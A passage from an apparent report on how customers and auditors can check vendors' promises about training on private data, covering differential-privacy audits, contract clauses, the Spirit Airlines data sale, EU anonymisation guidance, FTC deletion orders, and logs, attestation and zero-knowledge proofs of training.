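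The 2023 SNAKE contest shows how much easier it is to detect groups than single records. Contestants had to identify which households of five or more people were in a generator's 10,000-row training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the winning entry, MAMA-MIA, scored 0.61 against MST and 0.65 against PrivBayes at ε = 1. At ε = 10 it scored 0.79 and 0.71, well above the same attack's scores on single rows. For text, Mitchell and colleagues point out that planting several copies of a canary measures how much would leak about a small group with a shared secret.

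A vendor can choose a larger unit. Aketi and colleagues' version of private evolution protects a person with up to 64 reviews or tweets as a single unit. The clinic might want all its letters protected as one unit, because a per-letter ε of 1 gives its 10,000 letters together a formal ε of 10,000, which is effectively no guarantee. But then the synthetic letters must look much the same whether or not the vendor had any of the clinic's files. That can work for a vendor that pools data from hundreds of clinics, but it defeats the purpose if the vendor wants synthetic letters in this clinic's style.

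### Testing a promised epsilon

The proof sets an upper limit on the leakage. An audit works from below: if an attack succeeds more often than a given ε permits, the true ε must be larger. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) sets out the usual procedure:

1. Choose a dataset and a canary.
2. Run the generator many times, flipping a coin each time to decide whether to include the canary.
3. Score each output for signs of the canary and flag the high scores.
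4. Count the correct and false flags, allow for chance, and convert the two rates into a minimum ε.

Suppose the auditor flags 300 of 1,000 runs with the canary and 10 of 1,000 runs without it. Allowing for chance, the true positive rate is at least 27% and the false positive rate is at most 1.8%, with 95% confidence that both bounds hold. That means ε is at least ln(0.27 / 0.018), or about 2.7. A vendor that promised ε = 1 has broken its promise. A promise of ε = 4 is compatible with the result, but no audit can confirm it, because a better attack might still refute it.

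The number of runs also limits the ε an audit can establish. With 1,000 runs that include the canary and 1,000 that don't, even a perfect attack can't establish an ε above 5.6. Refuting a guarantee of ε = 10 this way would take about 81,000 runs of each kind. An auditor who knows the noise is Gaussian needs far fewer runs.

The most thorough audit of tabular data generators is by Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro. They tested two implementations each of PrivBayes, MST and DPWGAN, a generative adversarial network trained with added noise. Each experiment used 10,000 trained generators, with 6,000 to train the attack, 2,000 to choose its threshold and 2,000 to evaluate it. To maximize leakage, they also built tiny datasets, some with only two rows besides the canary. The table shows the lower bounds on ε they established when the promised value was 4.

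| Implementation | From the synthetic table | From the generator itself |
|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes (Hazy, a synthetic-data company) | 2.64 | 3.23 |
| MST (Smartnoise, a newer re-implementation) | 0.00 | 3.10 |
| DPWGAN (entry in a 2018 US government contest) | 0.00 | 3.02 |

For DPWGAN, the auditors also had to insert artificial gradients during training. For the version of MST entered in the contest, they established a lower bound on ε of 2.06 from the generator and about zero from the synthetic table. An auditor with only Smartnoise's synthetic tables would have found no leak in a generator that was using most of its privacy budget. The clinic should give almost no weight to a clean audit based only on synthetic tables, whatever ε the vendor claims.

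Private evolution shows a similar gap. Even with their most effective random strings, Aketi and colleagues could establish an ε of only 1.11, against a formal guarantee of 1.695. When they did not alter the candidate pool, they could establish only about 0.27 on Yelp reviews. Text generators have been audited less than table generators. Sun and colleagues criticize the developers of one private text generator for offering only anecdotal evidence about canaries.

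### Faults in the software

Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro found violations in five of the six implementations. The most common violation, found in four of them, was that the software read the list of possible values from the real data without adding noise. If Mrs Adler is the only patient with an adrenal tumour, the word appears on that list only when the vendor used her row, and adding noise to the counts does not hide it. This fault alone let an attacker who had only the synthetic table reach an AUC of 0.95 or more.

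One version of DPWGAN reused the same random seed on every run, so its noise never changed. The contest version had passed expert review, but for small ε its training length depended on the exact number of records. With an unusual batch size of one, the claimed ε was 0.1 but the actual ε was at least 35.8.

An older version of PrivBayes added too little noise, so its true ε was about twice what it claimed. In a tight audit, auditors measured 2.03 and 3.92 at claimed values of 1 and 2. At a claimed value of 10, they missed the fault because 2,000 test runs were too few to establish an ε that high. In the audits of ordinary-sized datasets, attacks based on the closest synthetic record missed nine of the 16 violations that a counting attack caught.

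The auditors found these faults by running the code thousands of times and then reading it. The clinic's auditor could do the same only if the vendor gave it access to the code.

### Auditing from a single run

Training a large language model 10,000 times for an audit is impractical. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) uses many canaries instead of many runs. The auditor flips a coin for each of, say, 5,000 canaries, adds those whose coins land heads to the training data, trains the model once, and scores all the canaries. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

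Under their theorem, ignoring δ, the number of correct guesses can't reliably exceed the number of heads from flipping a coin once per guess, if the coin lands heads with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε). That probability is 73% for ε = 1. An auditor who gets 850 of 1,000 guesses right can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that ε is at least 1.6.

Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier trained with DP-SGD and established lower bounds on ε of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5, where the guaranteed upper limits were 1, 2, 4 and 8. They watched every training step and planted artificial weight adjustments as canaries. The audit was much weaker when they had access only to the finished model, and it weakened further as they added ordinary training data. Part of the gap comes from the method itself, which could certify an ε of at most about 2.7 in an idealised example where the true value was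 4.38.

Several of these figures are also too high. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* that many auditors try several thresholds, or several numbers of guesses, and report whichever gives the largest ε. Steinke and colleagues had acknowledged doing this. In simulations where the true leakage was known, this practice overstated the leakage in up to 19.4% of audits with a nominal error rate of 5%.

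Dorseuil and colleagues reran earlier audits and corrected them, for instance by choosing the threshold on one part of the data and measuring on another. The corrected lower bounds on ε were 5% to 93% lower, with the largest drops at small ε. At a promised ε of 1, the one-run audit's bound fell from 0.55 in their rerun to 0.36. Part of the drop comes from the corrections being more cautious than necessary. The 2024 audit of table generators had already used separate models to choose its thresholds, so the objection about thresholds doesn't apply to it.

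The error matters most when an audit could lead to a lost contract or a fine. If the attack is strong, an uncorrected audit might wrongly fail as many as one in five correct implementations.

Newer one-run methods are meant to recover the lost power. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a variant in which the auditor plants one canary from each small set and guesses which one it was. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) uses the canaries' scores directly, based on the conjecture that the scores approach a bell curve, and gets tighter results than methods that turn scores into yes-or-no guesses. Amin and colleagues applied the one-run idea to synthetic text by withholding a random half of the job advertisements and deriving a minimum ε from the matches.

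### Bounded use is still use

If the vendor broke its promise and ran the clinic's letters through a generator with ε = 1 per letter, no test on a single letter could reliably show it, but the clinic might still detect it by pooling results across letters. If the clinic had withheld a random half of its letters, an auditor guessing which ones the vendor received could be right up to 73% of the time, and about 30 guesses would be enough to detect that the letters were used. With ε = 0.1, the auditor could be right at most 52.5% of the time and would need about 2,500 guesses. Real generators usually leak less than their guarantee allows, so the auditor would usually need more guesses than these.

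If the vendor protects each customer's data as a unit, pooling evidence across a customer's records fails too. With a customer-level ε of 1 and a false positive rate of 5%, no test on the output can detect the use of the clinic's entire archive more than 14% of the time. Stronger protection leaves customers with less evidence of how their data was used, and a dishonest vendor could add noise for that reason.

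Some would accept this and ask vendors to promise bounded influence instead of non-use. Most patients' main fear is that a stranger will learn something about them, and a small ε per patient limits that directly, in every derivative. The output can't prove non-use anyway, because no test can reliably distinguish data from a vendor that never opened the files from data produced with a very small customer-level ε. A promised ε is at least specific enough to be shown false, and Dorseuil and colleagues expect audits to check whether a practitioner has deployed weaker privacy than a regulator or a data protection agreement requires.

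The objection is that a promise not to use data often concerns more than leakage. The clinic may not want its doctors' phrasing and prescribing habits built into a product it will later have to buy, and a per-letter guarantee is designed to let a model learn those patterns. Mrs Adler may not have agreed to the use of her data. No value of ε answers either complaint, so limiting each letter's influence is a reasonable substitute for a promise not to disclose data but a poor one for a promise not to use it.

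Even as a promise about disclosure, differential privacy is only as good as its ε, the unit it protects and the code that implements it. A vendor could advertise differential privacy with an ε of 10 per letter while promising Mrs Adler almost nothing. Someone outside the company would find a smaller ε about as hard to check as a promise of non-use, because auditors saw the faults and leakage most clearly when they could run the generator themselves.

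## What do data-use commitments promise about derivatives?

A data-use commitment is a contractual, public or legal promise about what a company will not do with private data. The clinic's vendor promised not to train AI on the clinic's letters, then trained its writing assistant on 100,000 synthetic letters. The vendor can argue that it kept its promise, and whether that argument works may depend on the contract's exact wording.

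### Words that decide about synthetic data

In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud all ruled out training on customers' data by default, but in different words. OpenAI promised not to use customer content to develop or improve its services. Anthropic promised not to train models on customer content, and Google promised not to train or fine-tune models on customer data without permission.

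If a company has a language model rewrite the clinic's letters and then trains on the rewrites, it has used the letters to improve its service, which breaks a promise worded like OpenAI's. If it promised only not to train on the letters, it could argue that it kept its promise because the training data contained none of them. A court might well reject that defence, and other clauses may limit the company to uses that serve the customer. But the clinic would have to establish that the contract forbids training on rewrites before its auditor's evidence mattered.

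*Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, offers template clauses that mostly close this gap. It was written for the Intellectual Property Owners Association, a US trade body, and takes the customer's side throughout. The main clause forbids a provider to use customer data to train, fine-tune, validate, benchmark or evaluate any model, even if the data "has been de-identified, aggregated, or anonymized". They include altered data because re-identification is getting easier, anonymous data can still reveal trade secrets, and it may be impossible to get data back out of a model's weights.

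The clause doesn't mention synthetic data. The toolkit defines customer data as data that the customer owns or controls and has provided. That definition doesn't obviously cover letters that the vendor's generator produced. Those might count as the provider's own training data, which, according to the toolkit, the customer can't normally see.

Two other provisions do cover the synthetic letters. One bars the provider from using customer data "directly or indirectly" to train or improve a model that other customers use. In the other, the provider warrants that no "customer-derived improvement" has gone into its general models, meaning any improvement to a model that was "enabled by, trained on, derived from, or informed by" customer data. A writing assistant trained on synthetic versions of the clinic's letters would be hard to exclude from that definition.

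"Informed by" even covers an engineer reading twenty letters to write a better prompt. The drafters call this "insight laundering" and admit that a customer would struggle to detect or prove it.

The exceptions deserve as much attention as the prohibition:

- The provider may use customer data where necessary to prevent abuse or respond to security incidents. A vendor could claim that this allows it to train an abuse detector on the letters.
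- Improvements that come solely from customer feedback belong to a separate category with weaker protection. But the toolkit's definition of feedback excludes customer data, so if a doctor pastes Mrs Adler's letter into a complaint form, the letter stays protected.
- The provider may use aggregated and anonymised metadata about usage, as long as it combines several customers and contains nothing derived mainly from their inputs or outputs.
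- A fallback clause, for customers who can accept more risk, allows training on "irreversibly anonymized" data. The drafters warn that anonymisation is rarely irreversible and suggest tying the clause to a recognised standard.

Bridge and colleagues acknowledge that many of these restrictions are "difficult to verify technically" and treat the vendor's warranties as the main means of enforcement. If the vendor breaks one, the clinic can sue for breach of contract and perhaps for misuse of trade secrets. This gives the vendor a reason to comply but doesn't help the clinic detect a breach, so the toolkit also recommends audit rights.

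One definition in the toolkit does apply directly to a technical finding, because it classes "unintended memorization or reproduction" of customer data in a model's outputs as a security incident. If the assistant produced the text of Mrs Adler's letter, the clinic could invoke that provision without first proving that the vendor meant to train on it.

A vendor can delete a customer's files on schedule and still keep everything a shared model learned from them, as the lawyer Brown (2026) points out in *Customer data for AI use*. In his example, a manufacturer's equipment records teach a vendor's system to predict failures, and the system then helps the manufacturer's competitors, even though they never see a document. Removing names wouldn't prevent this. Brown therefore recommends that contracts specify what a system may learn, as well as who owns the data. The toolkit says that removing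 data afterwards will probably be impossible in most cases, and advises customers to assume that anything they put into an AI service will stay there permanently.

### Four promises and the evidence for each

A vendor might assure the clinic that it never uses customers' letters, that nothing in its products could reveal a patient, and that it deletes everything at the end of the contract. It can keep one of these promises while breaking another. For example, a vendor that ran the letters through a differentially private generator and then deleted them might break only the first.

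| Promise | What would refute it | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The record was not an input at any step | A trace of the record that coincidence can't explain, or a document that shows its use | A complete account of every input to every step |
| Nobody can recover the record | One extraction of a detail that nobody could have guessed | A proof that covers all attacks, including those not yet invented |
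| The record's influence is bounded | An audit that establishes a higher ε than the promised one | The proof, a review of the code, and evidence that this code processed the data |
| The vendor deleted the record and its derivatives | A surviving copy, or a trace in something built after the deletion date | A complete list of derivatives, with evidence that each one is gone |

Tests on a model or its synthetic data can produce many of the findings in the middle column but almost none in the right column. Confirmation depends mostly on what the vendor's systems recorded and whether an outsider can trust those records.

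The promise that a record was not an input is the broadest, because it covers uses that leave almost no trace. Suppose the vendor trains two generators on public data and uses the clinic's letters only to choose the better one. The toolkit's main clause forbids this as benchmarking. But a choice between two finished models can carry at most one bit of information about the letters, so no test of the chosen model could reliably reveal that Mrs Adler's letter was used.

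Whether a phantom disclosure breaks the second promise depends on the promise's wording. If the assistant gives out Mrs Adler's phone number because its base model was trained on the choir's website, the vendor has broken a promise that its product won't reveal patients' details, but not a promise that nobody can recover her letter.

Auditors can refute a promise of bounded influence only if it is specific. "We apply differential privacy" leaves out ε, the protected unit and the number of repeated uses, so no audit result could contradict it.

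A deletion promise needs a date so that auditors can tell which models can test it. Suppose the vendor certifies on 1 March that it has deleted the clinic's letters and everything made from them. If it releases a new assistant in June, and a marked story that the clinic had planted ranks first among 10,000 alternatives, then some of that material survived. The vendor may have kept the synthetic letters or started the June model from the old model's weights. The same result in a model released in February would prove that the vendor used the letters, but would not show whether it later deleted them.

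Deletion also destroys the auditor's best evidence, so a customer that suspects misuse should ask for an audit, or at least ask the vendor to preserve the files, before demanding deletion.

### The sale of Spirit Airlines' records

The clinic's vendor denies training on private records. The buyer of Spirit Airlines' data, however, said it wanted the records to improve its AI models, so the dispute over that sale was about everything else a commitment can cover.

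Spirit, a US budget airline, stopped flying in May 2026 and auctioned its internal data in bankruptcy. In August it selected Google's $10 million bid, with the AI training company Mercor as the backup at $7.5 million. According to PPC Land's (2026) review of the sale agreement, the lot included 100 million emails from 80,000 accounts, 500 million Microsoft Teams records, 516 software repositories and 175,658 employee records dating back to 1986. The lot excluded passenger profiles and loyalty accounts. Google told Bomey (2026, *Google buys Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents out of bankruptcy*) that it would receive no personal information because a third party would scrub the data first.

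The August agreement gave Google considerable influence over that third party. Constantin (2026), in *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data*, pointed out that the agent had to be "acceptable to or designated by" Google, that Google paid for the work, and that Spirit had to consider Google's comments on the process. Constantin called these terms ordinary commercial drafting, but said they did not sound like an independent audit. Google had a reason to want light anonymisation, which leaves better training data, but also a reason to want it done thoroughly, since any personal information left in would be a legal problem for the buyer.

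The agent had to certify that the result met two American standards, California's privacy act and, for health information, the federal health privacy rule. One way to satisfy the health rule is to remove 18 listed kinds of identifier. A scrubber following this list would remove the name, phone number and exact dates from Mrs Adler's letter, but could easily leave in the bees, the choir and the tumour.

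The agreement also required the agent to preserve "referential integrity", meaning the links between records. If the agent replaces a flight attendant's name with the same code everywhere, her emails, chats and schedules can still be recognized as one person's. The lot averages 1,250 emails and 6,250 Teams records per account, and a single revealing message could identify the sender of all of them. The links also make the archive valuable. Airways' *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data* suggests they could help Google train tools that piece together how a team handled a task.

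Google promised to keep the data de-identified and not to intentionally associate it with any person or household. It could pass the data on to others who accepted the same terms. PPC Land found no limit on the number of transfers and no duty to disclose who had received the data.

The flight attendants' union objected, and the court postponed its hearing. The union's main complaint, according to Willing (2026) in *Google’s Spirit Data Deal Raises $10MN Question*, was that the safeguards concerned consumers while the data was mostly about employees. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) made the same criticism in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly*. Both are lawyers at the privacy group EPIC, which filed a brief supporting the union. The wording may have protected more people than these critics feared, because California's act counts any resident of the state, including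 employees, as a consumer. But most of Spirit's staff would have been protected only under a generous reading of the contract.

Willing also describes how control over the data cleaning affected the bidding. Google opened at $5 million. Mercor offered the same amount if a third party cleaned the data and $7 million if Mercor could use its own tools, and later raised the second offer to $10 million. Spirit's banker told the court that a documented de-identification process might decide the auction regardless of price.

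Google accepted new terms on 9 November. *Google Accepts Privacy Safeguards for Spirit Data* (Vasile, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, lists the excluded records as medical files, drug and alcohol test results, performance reviews, payroll information and grievance filings. Google still gets most of what it wanted, including the emails and chats. The data must be de-identified to a higher standard than before, and an independent reviewer must examine the contractor's assessment of the re-identification risk before the contractor can certify the data. The union has a say in choosing that reviewer, according to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026). Google must keep the data confidential and may not knowingly identify, or try to identify, anyone in it.

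Judge Sean Lane approved the sale on 17 November, finding that the "procedures for the deidentification, transformation and preparation of the data" complied with data protection law. The contractor had not yet carried out those procedures, so the finding doesn't establish that nobody can identify a flight attendant from the resulting data.

The deal covers little compared with the four promises. Spirit's emails are meant to be inputs, and the reported terms don't limit any employee's influence on a model or require Google to delete models later. The terms deal with recovery, and the checks for it happen mainly before the data reaches Google. Vasile reports that an independent monitor will also oversee Google's handling of the data, so checking would continue after delivery, but Smalley and Airways describe only a review of the de-identification. No account mentions testing the trained models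 or limiting the synthetic data that Google might generate from the emails. If a model later repeated an employee's message, Google might be in breach of confidentiality, but it would not have broken its promise not to identify people on purpose.

Medical facts can appear in the data even when medical files are excluded. For example, a supervisor's email about why someone missed three weeks of flights is a business record. De-identification should remove the name, but the reason for the absence may remain, linked to everything else that person wrote.

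The parties could have made later testing much easier by withholding a random sample of the messages as controls. They would have had to sample whole conversations rather than accounts, because a message removed from the sender's mailbox would still be in the recipients'. The withheld conversations would also have needed the same scrubbing as the rest, or the test might detect only differences in scrubbing. The excluded personnel files can't serve as controls because they differ in kind from everything Google bought.

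Critics doubt that the promise against re-identification will hold. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs the privacy company Cloaked, told Smalley that whenever someone copies, licenses or breaches such a dataset, somebody finds a way to connect the data points. PPC Land quotes the privacy lawyer Alan Chapell, who noticed that Google has resisted sharing search data with rivals by arguing that true anonymisation is nearly impossible. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, because search queries and office emails are different data, but both are free text written by identifiable people, which is especially hard to anonymise.

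### When synthetic data counts as personal data

If a promise doesn't mention derivatives, privacy law may still cover them. In the European Union, that depends on whether the derivative is personal data. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), defines data as anonymous if it doesn't relate to an identified or identifiable person. The EDPB, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted the draft in July for public consultation, and it is meant to replace the regulators' 2014 guidance.

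Under the three criteria for anonymous data, nobody should be able to isolate a person's record, link records about the same person, or infer something specific about a person. The law firm Pearl Cohen explains that an inference counts only if it concerns an identified individual and affects that person's rights, and that data can still be anonymous if the remaining risk is negligible.

Under this draft, membership inference becomes a legal test as well as a technical one. PPC Land reports that being able to determine that someone's data was in a training set can breach the inference criterion even if it reveals nothing else about them, but an inference from general patterns does not breach it. The guidelines give the example of a bank that predicts a new applicant's risk of default from anonymised loan records, where the prediction would be the same whether or not the applicant's own data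 was in the file. An auditor makes the same comparison by subtracting the success rate on unused records.

The acceptable level of attack success is still a matter of judgement. Attacks that do little better than guessing on most people have been right almost every time about a few outliers, and a regulator who looks only at averages would miss the risk to those outliers.

Whether data is anonymous can also depend on who holds it, because holders differ in what they can realistically do to identify people. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) describes this as a "relative" approach, which the EU Court of Justice endorsed in *EDPS v SRB*. The synthetic letters might therefore be anonymous for a university that downloads them but personal data for the vendor, which can compare them with the originals it holds.

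Pearl Cohen notes that the draft treats anonymisation itself as processing of personal data, which needs a lawful basis and documentation. The vendor that ran Mrs Adler's letter through a generator would therefore need a lawful basis even if the synthetic letters revealed nothing about her.

Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, either directly or through ordinary queries, is insignificant. The developer must document this, which helps outsiders who couldn't establish it alone.

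Utah's 2024 law on AI policy defines synthetic data as data that algorithms or statistical models generate and that contains no personal data, and groups it with de-identified data. The definition assumes that personal data is absent, which an auditor would want to check. A generated letter containing a real person's phone number might not count as synthetic data under the law, but someone would have to inspect the letter to find out.

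There is a reasonable case for leaving synthetic data outside privacy law. Most synthetic records don't correspond to a real person, and rights such as access and correction make little sense for patients who don't exist. Hospitals could share synthetic data with researchers who can't obtain real files. If the law treated synthetic letters exactly like real ones, the vendor would have less reason to make them. The EDPB itself wants anonymisation to allow "free and fruitful use of data".

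The case against exempting synthetic data is that "synthetic" describes how the data was made, and exposure depends on much more. Yao and colleagues found that a synthetic table can pass the industry's usual check and still leave some people badly exposed. An exemption would cover the worst generators along with the best. It would also give companies an easy way around a purpose limit. A company that collected letters for storage could generate similar letters and train on those.

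Much of the disagreement goes away if synthetic data is exempt from privacy law only when its holder has shown that individual records don't noticeably affect it, using attacks on the most unusual records as well as typical ones. The EDPB's draft is close to this position. Such an exemption wouldn't satisfy people who object to the use itself, but consent rules and contracts can address that objection.

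### Disclosure and deletion

Two laws now require developers to disclose information about synthetic training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to the public in the state to post a high-level summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information and whether they used synthetic data generation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's template for that summary has a section where providers identify the AI models that generated any synthetic data.

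The clinic could learn from these summaries that its vendor trained on synthetic letters, which might be its first reason to suspect anything, but not whose letters the generator had learned from. A specialised writing assistant may also fall outside the EU duty, which concerns general-purpose models. However, if internal documents later contradict a published summary, the clinic has evidence of a false statement by the developer as well as of a broken contract.

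The U.S. Federal Trade Commission has gone further and ordered companies to destroy models. Its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage app that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition, required the company to delete models and algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with those pictures. A 2022 settlement imposed a similar duty on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data it had collected from children.

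Whether such an order covers synthetic data depends on its wording. If an order against the clinic's vendor used the same wording as Everalbum's, it would probably cover the generator, which trained on the letters directly. It would be less certain to cover the writing assistant, and the 100,000 synthetic letters may fall outside it because they are neither a model nor an algorithm. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over facial recognition in its shops, was broader. It covered algorithms "or other products" developed from customers' images, a phrase that would naturally describe a synthetic dataset. Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete what they held.

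According to Opinion 28/2024, European regulators may similarly order a company to erase an unlawfully processed dataset or, in some cases, the model itself. But if a developer trains a model unlawfully and then makes it truly anonymous, the opinion's position is that the original breach shouldn't affect the model's later operation, provided that the operation involves no personal data. The vendor could then keep the benefit of the clinic's letters, so a finding that the model still leaks would matter a great deal to both the vendor and the clinic.

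None of these American orders required anyone to prove from the outside that a particular photo had influenced a particular model. The agency investigated, and the company agreed to the terms and then had to work out which of its models came from the data. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury.

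## Could logs, attestation or cryptographic proofs verify a commitment?

A company can obey an order to delete everything it made from certain photos only if it recorded what it made from them. Such records could also let an outsider check a company's promise about how it uses data without searching any output for traces of that data. How much they prove depends on who writes them and whether anyone else can test them.

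### A log from letter to model

A lineage log records what went into each item in a pipeline. If the vendor rewrites the clinic's letters, the log could work like this:

1. The vendor computes a hash of every private letter, prompt and program it uses. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if one character of the original changes.
2. For each synthetic letter, the vendor writes an entry with the letter's own hash, the hashes of everything that went into it, and the model and settings that produced it.
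3. The vendor hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.
4. The vendor publishes the root, with a date, in a public log that accepts additions but no edits.
5. The training software recomputes the root before it loads any data and stops if the two differ.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper on training-data sabotage, describes a pipeline with these last three steps, in which each stage also signs its output before the next stage uses it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) adds each item's source, licence and preprocessing code to its entry. To show that one entry is among 100,000, the vendor reveals that entry and 17 hashes, without disclosing the other 99,999 entries.

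The contents of a log entry depend on the generator. A rewritten letter has one source. A letter from a fine-tuned generator depends on all 10,000 private letters, so its entry has to point to the generator's whole training set. In private evolution, the entry has to include the letters used in the voting. A log that named only the public model and its prompt would show no private data, even though all the clinic's letters had influenced the result.

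Hashing takes almost no compute compared with generating text. But the vendor writes the entries, so the signatures and the root show that nobody changed an entry after publication, but not that it was true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about software that fetches data from the web, which can prove that a weather report came from a particular site but not that it was raining. A false entry is still useful to the clinic later, because it is a dated, signed statement that an email or a former employee could contradict.

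### Replaying part of the training

A log is harder to fake if an outsider can repeat some of the logged work. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) propose that the trainer give a verifier a training transcript containing the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints (copies of the weights that developers save during training anyway). The verifier then makes three checks.

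The first requirement is that the trainer committed in advance to the random seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Otherwise, a dishonest trainer could choose convenient starting weights or invent training examples that push the weights toward a desired result. Invented examples would be especially easy to hide in a synthetic dataset, where nobody expects the examples to be real.

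The second check uses memorisation. A model predicts text it has just trained on better than similar unseen text, and this advantage peaks at the next checkpoint and then fades. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. If the trainer used the claimed data between two checkpoints, the model's advantage on that data should therefore peak at the second checkpoint.

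The verifier can use the same effect to estimate how much of the claimed data the trainer skipped. It measures how much the model's advantage on each unseen text changed between the checkpoints, and sets a cutoff below which the lowest 10% of those changes fall. Texts the model trained on should rarely fall below that cutoff, perhaps 1% of the time. If the trainer skipped 40% of the claimed texts, then 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6% of them would fall below it. Dividing by 10% gives 46%, an upper estimate of the share skipped.

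This check finds text that the vendor claimed to use but didn't. The clinic is worried that the vendor used letters it didn't claim, and the third check is better suited to finding those. The verifier retrains the model from one checkpoint to the next on the claimed data and compares the result with the vendor's next checkpoint. Hardware noise prevents an exact match, so the verifier accepts a small difference relative to how far the weights moved. The effect of Mrs Adler's letter would almost certainly fall within that tolerance. Choi and colleagues say a verifier using a practical amount of compute is nearly certain to miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few items.

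Even a large addition can go undetected if the verifier retrains only a sample. Suppose the transcript has 1,000 segments and the vendor added clinic letters in ten of them. A verifier who retrains 50 segments at random has about a 40% chance of picking at least one of the ten. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that a cheat could splice together segments from different runs, leaving a mismatch only at the joins, which random samples rarely include. To detect splices, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model's memory of its training text fades over time, so it should still partly remember the text from just before a join.

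Their checks can use as little as 1.3% of the computation of the original training run. In a newer proposal, *Training Witnesses* (2026), the trainer records a "tape" during training. A verifier should be able to check the tape with much less work than a full rerun, though the work still grows with the length of the run.

Confidentiality is the larger obstacle, because the verifier sees all the data and weights, and the vendor can hardly show one clinic's auditor the letters of other clinics. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests rerunning training segments in a data centre that both sides trust.

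### Signed statements from secure hardware

Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, an area where a program can run without interference from the rest of the machine. The chip hashes the program as it loads, runs it, and signs a statement that includes the hash. The signing key traces back to the manufacturer. In a process called remote attestation, an outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published program. If the program also reports the hashes of its inputs and outputs, the statement shows that the program produced those outputs from those inputs.

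Attestation adds little running time. When Akgül and colleagues ran the controlling part of their fine-tuning software in a hardware-protected environment, the run took 3–6% longer, although most of the numerical work stayed outside that environment. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer and its resistance to attack. Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, object that these environments remain vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing.

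The hardware can also run the audit. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes earlier work that ran AI safety tests on such hardware, so that outsiders could confirm which model was tested and that nobody had altered the results. The clinic and the vendor could do the same. The clinic would load its letters and a random holdout set, the vendor would load its 100,000 synthetic letters, and a program that both had inspected would count the matches for the clinic's letters and for the holdout set and release only those counts. The vendor could cheat by loading a different dataset, so the program should first check the dataset against the root that the vendor published before training.

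### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The checker doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer or an inspector. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, built a system called ZkAudit that applies the idea to training:

1. The trainer publishes a commitment to each training item. A commitment hides the item but prevents the trainer from changing it later.
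2. A public source of randomness sets the order of the data.
3. For each training step, the trainer produces a proof that the new weights follow from the old weights and the committed data.
4. The trainer publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. An outsider sends a question about the data or the model, written as a program. The trainer runs it privately and returns the answer, with a proof that it ran that program on the committed data and weights.

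The proofs take milliseconds to check but are slow to produce, because the trainer has to convert every multiplication in training into a form the proof system can handle. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) compares the published overheads of several systems, including Kaizen, which proves the training of image classifiers, and Confidential-DPproof, which proves that training followed a differentially private procedure. The table adds results on language models.

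| System | What it proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | One training step on one image | Image classifier, 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds |
| Kaizen | One training step | Image classifier, 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| Confidential-DPproof | A differentially private training run | Logistic regression, 41,000 | 100 hours |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One training step, added LoRA weights only | Language model | 16.8–31.2 seconds |
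| ZKPROV | A link between a signed dataset and a change in weights, but no training steps | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.8–1.5 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A model's error on text the auditor chooses, but no training steps | Language models, 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | Same | Language model, 13 billion | 131 seconds |

The fastest methods prove the least. In ZKPROV, a trusted authority such as a hospital signs a description of its dataset. The provider fine-tunes a model, subtracts the old weights from the new ones, and multiplies the difference by a list of random-looking numbers derived partly from the hospital's signature. The proof shows that the provider did this arithmetic correctly and holds a valid signature. Namazi and colleagues say that this binds the model to the dataset, but the arithmetic works for any change in weights and doesn't check that the data caused it. A provider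 with a signed dataset could therefore fine-tune on something else entirely and still produce a valid proof.

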